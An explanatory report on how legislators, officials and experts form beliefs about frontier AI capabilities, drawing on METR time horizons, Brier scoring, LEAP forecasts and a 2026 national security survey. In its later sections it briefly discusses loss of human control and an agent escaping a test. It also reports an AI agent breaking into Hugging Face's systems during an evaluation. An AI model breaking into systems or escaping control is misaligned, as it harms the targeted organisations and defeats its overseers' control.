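# How non-technical decision makers form beliefs about frontier AI capabilities

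## What a belief about AI capabilities is, and when it is accurate

Most of the people who decide how societies regulate, buy and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no technical training in it. They are legislators and their staff, ministers and civil servants, military commanders, and the executives of firms that adopt AI systems. Their decisions increasingly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Few decision makers can test such a model systematically. A legislator who votes on a safety bill, or a chief executive who freezes hiring because he or she expects software agents to take over the work, acts on a belief about what the models can do, and that belief may be right, wrong, or too vague to be either.

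### Why beliefs matter apart from the facts

The usual argument for studying leaders' beliefs separately from the facts comes from international relations. In *Deterrence and Perception*, an essay from the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that statesmen's perceptions often differ from reality and from their opponents' perceptions, and that policies go wrong when their makers ignore this. Hitler expected Britain and France to declare war in September 1939 but doubted that they would go on fighting once Poland had fallen, so Britain's actual resolve could not deter him.

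Leaders misjudge capabilities as well as intentions, and they can overestimate one new way of fighting while underestimating another. Jervis (1988) recounts in *War and Misperception* that before the Second World War, governments greatly overestimated what strategic bombing could do, while few people expected a fast armoured offensive to bring down France. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, expect a similar pattern with AI. In their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, they warn against treating AI as a war-winning weapon in one domain while dismissing it in another.

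Beliefs are harder to observe than decisions, and neither can be reliably inferred from the other. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, so even a defeat would not have shown that its leaders had misjudged the odds. Similarly, a legislator who thinks AI-designed weapons are unlikely can still vote for strict rules on them because the harm would be so great. Public statements can also mislead. Jervis notes that historians must distinguish what a statesman believes from what he wants others to think he believes, and readers of a minister's speech on AI face the same problem.

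### Four claims about AI and software

Someone who says that AI can write software may be making any of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that a model can do it at its best, that a model does it reliably in ordinary use, that future models will do it, or that jobs, productivity or security will change as a result.

**Capability** here means what a model can do when well prompted and equipped. Testers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Some groups merge many benchmarks into one index, which is convenient but loses information. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on one such index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. An official who bought a model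 for software work based on the overall score would have chosen the wrong one.

A raw benchmark score means little to an outsider, which is why the nonprofit evaluator METR reports a time horizon instead: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It chooses suitable tools for the model on a small practice set, runs the model six times on every task in a larger set, and fits a curve relating success to human time. In its simplest form the curve is

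$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $p(t)$ the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ the steepness of the fall. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives a horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is always shorter. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has only a 4-hour horizon at 80%. For someone deciding how much work to hand over without review, the 80% figure is the more useful one, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out, but the 50% figure makes the headlines.

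A claim about AI capability is incomplete unless it names the kind of work. METR's newest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are an example. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks behind that figure are mainly technical ones with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

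A time horizon is a poor guide to **reliability in ordinary use**. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who tried only tasks from one of those groups would form a confident but mistaken view. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, a computer can grade them, and their lengths are based on how long they take people new to the project. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

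Experiments with working programmers have not settled how AI affects their speed. METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In a second round, begun in August 2025, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the later data unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and the true gain was probably larger.

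In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that staff at the research group Epoch AI tried the leading models on their own regular work, including graphic design and research planning. The two best models averaged 65% on the grading scheme. Hong (2026) tested newer models a few weeks later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results don't contradict the week-long time horizon, and an executive should believe both.

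**Forecasts** concern models that do not exist yet. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March that looked far too low, because a model released in February already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra (2026) raised the guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The working week in METR's November results, if it means about 40 hours, is at the upper edge of the January range and well below the March revision. The comparison is loose, since METR had changed its tasks in between, but it suggests how easily a specialist can guess too low and then correct too far.

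**Effects** depend on much besides the model. Epoch AI treats the time a person would have needed to write AI-written code as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. Effects are hard to measure even with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up the development of further AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central estimate is that capabilities now advance at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so a legislator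 who accepts the figure is relying on METR's judgement.

Public debate often combines all four claims under the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ on how much cognitive work the system must be able to do, how well it must do it, and whether it must do it in practice or only in tests. If one official expects AGI in 2028 and another expects it in 2040, they may have the same models in mind but define AGI differently.

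### Calibration and the Brier score

Beliefs about the future are usually matters of probability, and one way to judge them is by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Someone who systematically overestimates or underestimates AI capabilities is miscalibrated.

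The standard score for such forecasts comes from meteorology. For one event it is

$$(p - \text{outcome})^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose an official gives probabilities for five developments in AI over the coming year, and two of them happen:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Score |
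|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The average is 0.64 / 5 = 0.128. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes false confidence heavily. If the official had rounded each probability to 0 or 1, four forecasts would have been perfect, but the third would have had a squared error of 1, raising the average to 0.2.

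Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau designed the score so that forecasters could gain nothing by misstating their real opinion. The version in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure used here. Brier also checked a series of 85 forecasts against the weather that followed. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones, but rain fell on only half the occasions to which they had given a chance of 80% or more.

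Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. On the 0-to-1 scale, that constant forecast scores 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored better, at 0.095. Likewise, an official who gives every prediction about AI a middling probability may avoid being badly wrong without ever being informative.

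A single surprise can prove a person miscalibrated only if they claimed certainty, as a fair number of people in politics do. Jervis observes that if a person thinks something will happen nine times out of ten, its failure to happen once does not make the judgement wrong. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten unrelated predictions, each with 90% confidence, will still miss at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Four or more misses would be good grounds for suspicion, since luck alone produces them only about 1.3% of the time. Similarly, Cotra's January forecast gave a one-in-five chance to a horizon above 40 hours, so that outcome alone would not show that the forecast was miscalibrated.

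Questions about AI are also usually related. A single new training method can make a dozen forecasts wrong in the same direction, so poor results on ten questions in one year may mostly reflect one unexpected development.

### Three standards of comparison

A researcher can judge whether a minister's belief is accurate by comparing it with what experts think, what models do in tests, or what later happens.

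Expert opinion is the easiest to collect, but a minister who disagrees with the experts isn't necessarily wrong. A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the difficulty. It covered 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The specialists gave a median 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended month-long projects, the two groups gave much closer medians of 20.5% and 18%.

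The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the chance of extreme consequences for society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tripled pace. The samples are tiny, but a minister who put the chance of such an event at 5% would be giving it more than ten times the superforecasters' medians and less than a third of the specialists'.

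Measured performance is a suitable standard for judging claims about present models. It is more reliable than opinion, though less exact than the charts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift any single time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is also much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It would therefore be unfair to mark an official wrong for being off by half, but an official who thinks the best models still fail at ten-minute programming tasks is wrong by any reading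 of the data.

Later outcomes are the natural test of a forecast if it was definite enough to check. They show less about how well the forecaster reasoned. Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or arguments than the military officials who disagreed. Outcomes also arrive late, so on the day of a vote about models that nobody has built yet, a forecast can be compared only with what experts expect.

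## What technical experts and trained forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

The fullest record of what experts expect from AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. About once a month, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public answer its forecasting questions. Its designers chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the results approximate the advice a well-connected official might get. The experts' forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low.

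### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three surveys, which 339 experts answered at least in part. Of these experts, 119 work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks and research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Another 76 are computer scientists, more than half of them professors, and 68 are economists. The remaining 76 work in the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

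LEAP pays its panelists and gives prizes for accuracy, which it measures with scoring rules from the same family as the Brier score. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists, 280 completed a survey. Referrals and other sources supplied the rest of the panel. Among those who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that overlaps heavily with research on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. The share working at a top AI lab was 8%, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and the results barely changed, but reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. The public sample is also unusual because it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research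 projects, and who probably think harder about the questions than most voters would.

The policy researchers' forecasts are similar to those of the computer scientists and industry staff. The four expert groups form six pairs, and comparing each pair on 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them, where chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups expect similar futures, but add that the subgroups were small enough that modest differences could have gone undetected. These policy researchers study AI policy for a living, and legislators, who do not, may think differently.

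The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the 68 forecasts and more on 21%. The median expert thought AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the 2030 medians were 75% for experts and 50% for the public. But the two groups' forecasts overlapped substantially. A randomly chosen expert expected faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts and mostly lower on the rest.

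Experts disagree with each other at least as much as they disagree with the public. A quarter of them expected AI to assist no more than 9% of work hours in 2030, and another quarter expected at least 30%. An official who consults two or three of them could easily hear only low estimates or only high ones.

### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The table gives the main results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which includes no AGI forecast from the public.

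| Question (median answers) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year this happens, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year a model achieves 80% success on software tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

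**AGI** here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Under this demanding definition, a system that did nearly all office work very well but failed at one profession would not count, nor would one that did everything at ten times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

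The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave a median probability of 80%. Combining the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and even odds only in the late 2050s. The experts' conditional forecasts also put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, or 20% without the condition. These products are approximate, since the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they said, and it would be a worse mistake to take it to mean that nothing dramatic will happen before 2050.

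The forecasts for **time horizons** quickly became outdated. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon on METR's benchmark was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts' median.

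METR's November results suggest that the year-end forecasts were far too low, since models were finishing tasks about a working week long. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would put the 80% horizon at about 10 hours, if the success curve has a steepness of 1. Doubling the May measurement every 3.6 months until November also gives about 10 hours. Both estimates are rough, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and a shallower curve could put the first estimate below 7 hours. If they are about right, the 80% horizon passed eight hours in 2026, four years earlier than the median expert expected and eleven years earlier than the public did.

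Expectations about AI's impact had also risen modestly since the first survey in the summer of 2025. The panel uses a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts who answered both times raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Over nine months of rapid progress, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much.

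### A share of votes reported as a probability

The original paper on LEAP's first survey misreported one of its most quotable findings. Panelists read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every freelance software engineer and compresses years of research into months or less. The paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching this scenario and a 28% chance of it matching the "slow" one.

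Survey respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario when asked at the end of 2030. Readers pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability $q$, and expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $b$ to choose it anyway if it does not. The share the panelist should expect is

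$$qa + (1 - q)b$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a person who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely should answer 18%. With the same values, the published 23% implies a belief of about 16%. If $b$ is 0.2 instead, the implied belief is only about 4%. The answer is sure to equal the person's probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right.

Some respondents also probably didn't answer the question as written. The scenarios take up several pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving a probability instead. The averages therefore mix answers to different questions in unknown proportions, and rewording the report can't separate them.

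The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It reasonably defends the question on the grounds that nobody can objectively score a forecast that progress will be "rapid", whereas organisers can check how a panel voted and reward accuracy. But asking experts for both their own probability and the expected vote would have avoided the problem.

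Another objection was that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to pick it as the nearest match. In that scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. The institute replied that the words "best matching" allowed for such answers, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

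The scenario question's confusing wording doesn't affect the forecasts about benchmarks, dates or electricity use. But on the scenario question itself, the public gave "rapid" 26%, more than the experts' 23%, and this reversal of the usual pattern may be meaningless because the wording was so confusing.

The institute's summaries have drawn at least one other complaint, about results it published in February 2026 on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word "bullish" for the superforecasters' views and points readers to the more careful full report. Good Judgment, which maintains the official list of superforecasters, has an interest in the matter. But officials and their staff are more likely to see the summary than the full report, so loose wording there can matter more than the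 report's careful tables.

### The record since 2022

The longest test of these groups so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. These are the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

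Treating each result as an event that happened, the Brier score is the square of one minus the stated probability:

| Result | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.618 | 9.3% | 0.823 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.563 | 7.2% | 0.861 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.319 | 20.1% | 0.638 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.3% | 0.955 |
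| Average | 24.6% | 0.584 | 9.7% | 0.819 |

Every score is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters came close to the worst possible score, and the experts did only a little better.

The four bad scores are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same advances in language models produced all four results. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain their AI errors, which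 had a cause specific to AI.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend. This result is useful to officials without technical training, who cannot judge an argument about neural network architectures but can ask an adviser what the current trend is and why the adviser's forecast departs from it. This approach has limits because many of the resolved questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and both favour simple rules.

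There was also almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. A legislator therefore cannot settle an argument about extinction risk by finding out which side predicted benchmark results more accurately.

LEAP's experts made the same error on newer questions. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

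According to a reader's comment on that article, the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, for a total of three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI had already solved. The experts' forecasts were still far off, but part of their error was not anticipating how much a score can jump on a test this small.

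### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking test of LEAP's forecasts came from mathematics. In August and September 2025, the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially assisting in solving one, by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

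On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organisations that support Lean, the proof-checking software, endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge says that he guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), credits AI alone.

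The forecast question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports that a solution has been found by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important and would probably not have existed without the AI. The institute does not have to award the prize.

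That distinction matters because the Clay Mathematics Institute has published a statement on the proof, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but has not paid the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) explains that formal verification is not enough under the prize rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute could take years to award the money but confirm much sooner that a solution exists. If it confirms this before the end of 2027, and the five mathematicians agree about Claude's part, the experts' medians will score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16 for the three dates.

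The first of those scores would be a slightly unfair measure of the panel's mathematical judgment. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and payment, and thought this nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030. They were forecasting the award of the prize, which the question did not ask about. Others doubted AI's capability, arguing that current models could only recombine known techniques and that a Millennium Problem would need new concepts or an entirely different kind of AI. Their argument failed for the Riemann hypothesis.

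The optimists' reasoning was not much better. They often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes equation from fluid dynamics. But a different company produced the proof, and it was for a different problem. Those panelists were right about the outcome, but their evidence had little to do with it.

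### Pace and consequences

Experts who agree about how capable AI will become may still disagree about its economic effects. Almost all experts in LEAP's first survey expected FrontierMath scores to rise steeply, and three quarters forecast at least 60% by 2030, up from 19% at the time. But they disagreed about whether white-collar employment would grow or shrink. The median expert expected 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025, while a quarter of the panel expected a fall of at least 4% and another quarter expected a rise of at least 5% (Murphy et al.).

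In 2026, researchers asked economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public to forecast how far AI would progress and what would then happen to growth, productivity, labour-force participation and inequality. Disagreement among the experts came more from their views on these economic effects than from their views on AI progress. The earlier small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested the same.

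LEAP's later surveys have moved further in this direction. The ninth dealt with catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime. The tenth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers possible benefits of rapid progress, including a ten-year gain in life expectancy. These forecasts will take far longer to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, and past accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to how much to trust them. When an official asks an expert whether AI will cause mass unemployment, the answer depends on employers, customers and governments as well as on models, and a computer scientist has no special record of predicting what those groups will do.

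## What legislators and national security officials believe

There is less evidence about the beliefs of people in government than about those of LEAP's panelists, who study or build AI. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 survey of US national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The median respondent expected AI with human-level ability in every field by 2032. For legislators, the main evidence is a machine-coded record of public statements by members of Congress, along with older surveys of local US officials and British members of parliament.

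### Who answered the IST survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks and participants' suggestions. They sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026, offering respondents $150 to answer more than 70 questions. Because this is a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach, its percentages cannot be generalized to the whole national security workforce. Most respondents answered online, but 16 answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers than they would in private.

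Many of the respondents had held senior posts. About 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of those had served in the Defense Department, a third in the Executive Office of the President, and 17% in Congress or one of its support agencies. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey, said at the launch event that the institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

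The respondents are also unusually involved with AI. Of them, 93% have engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% deal with AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Most use AI tools at least several times a week. A base commander or budget official with no interest in AI was unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the study, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The funder's position did not necessarily distort the answers, but many of the questions concerned catastrophe and loss of control, and people already worried about those things may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy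 issue. The foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias, but inviting more people through the same networks would reduce random error without reducing this bias.

### What the respondents expect

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. An "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) system would significantly surpass humans in all domains. For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event.

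The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI-like systems was 2032, with 63% giving that year or earlier and 80% giving 2035 or earlier. They expected superintelligence to follow quickly, with a median year of 2038, though twenty said it would never happen.

About one respondent in six gave their three years in an impossible order. Seventeen mixed them up, for example by putting the 90% year before the 50% year, and two more gave them exactly backwards. The median dates probably still hold, since the researchers kept everyone's middle figure, but the errors suggest that even people who work on AI policy find it hard to express uncertainty in percentiles.

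The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the low and high ends, so few respondents were near the median. When asked whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39% were confident and 39% were sceptical.

Their estimates of disaster were much lower. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. These answers are compatible if most losses of control would be limited or reversible. They may also reflect different readings of "outside human control", which could mean an agent escaping a test for a day, a permanent takeover, or something in between.

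The organisers sometimes overstated these results. At the launch, according to Mauro, the lead author said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, which is far from very confident. The foreword also claims that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but only 56 of the 111 gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit and nine put it in the same range. These 34 are a majority of the 56 but less than a third of the sample.

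Some answers concerned present capabilities, which are easier to check. Respondents with relevant expertise, who took an optional section on cybersecurity, generally thought that AI agents could already assist with offensive hacking tasks and often perform them alone. On July 21, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The incident showed that the respondents' view of what agents could do was sound. Their fears about loss of control were not a reaction to it, since they had answered before it was disclosed.

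Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch audience that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons and that 33% expected it to within two to three years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the two groups together at about two-thirds. Hopkins found more agreement among the respondents than in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The agreement had limits, since many respondents saw designing a pathogen as the easy part and growing, storing and spreading it as the real obstacle.

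Their trust in current systems also varied with the job. They named cyber defence (78%) and intelligence analysis (73%) as the government functions that could gain most from AI. Those who answered the nuclear questions trusted today's AI only with protective functions in nuclear command and control, and 96% of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What they think of their colleagues

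In an open question, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to name the most significant gap in the US national security community's understanding of AI. The most common answer was the speed of AI progress. Respondents described officials who assume they have more time than they do, are only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago, and make plans that don't account for AI agents. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. In their summary, the researchers describe near-universal agreement that the sector underestimates the pace of progress.

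Respondents were asked to name a gap, so their answers were bound to include one, and "near-universal" refers only to those who chose to write an answer. The complaint is still informative because most of them are AI specialists describing colleagues who are not. If they are right, the average national security official expects slower progress than the 111 respondents do, and it is a mistake to quote 2032 as the view of the national security community.

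Others thought leaders both overestimate and underestimate AI. One respondent thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build language models into military equipment. Several called today's models too unreliable for national security work without detailed human checking, and many blamed a lack of in-house expertise that leaves the government dependent on companies. A leader can easily expect too much of today's models and too little of the models of 2028.

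A vocal minority rejected the idea of AGI. They argued that it doesn't help anyone make policy and that companies bend the definition to attract investment. They were probably the most likely to skip the question about dates, which seems to have been optional. If they did, the median date was earlier than it would have been if everyone had answered.

### Do the dates match professional forecasts?

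Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions", but neither of the two sources they cite supports this well.

One is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about the first "weakly general" AI system. Its median forecast is September 2027, about five years before the respondents' 2032, and even the range Metaculus displays ends in November 2029. The platform's stricter question on "general AI" fits much better. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on that question gave a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026, and the median has since moved to November 2030. The IST respondents' answer falls between those two dates, so the claim would have been reasonable with a different citation.

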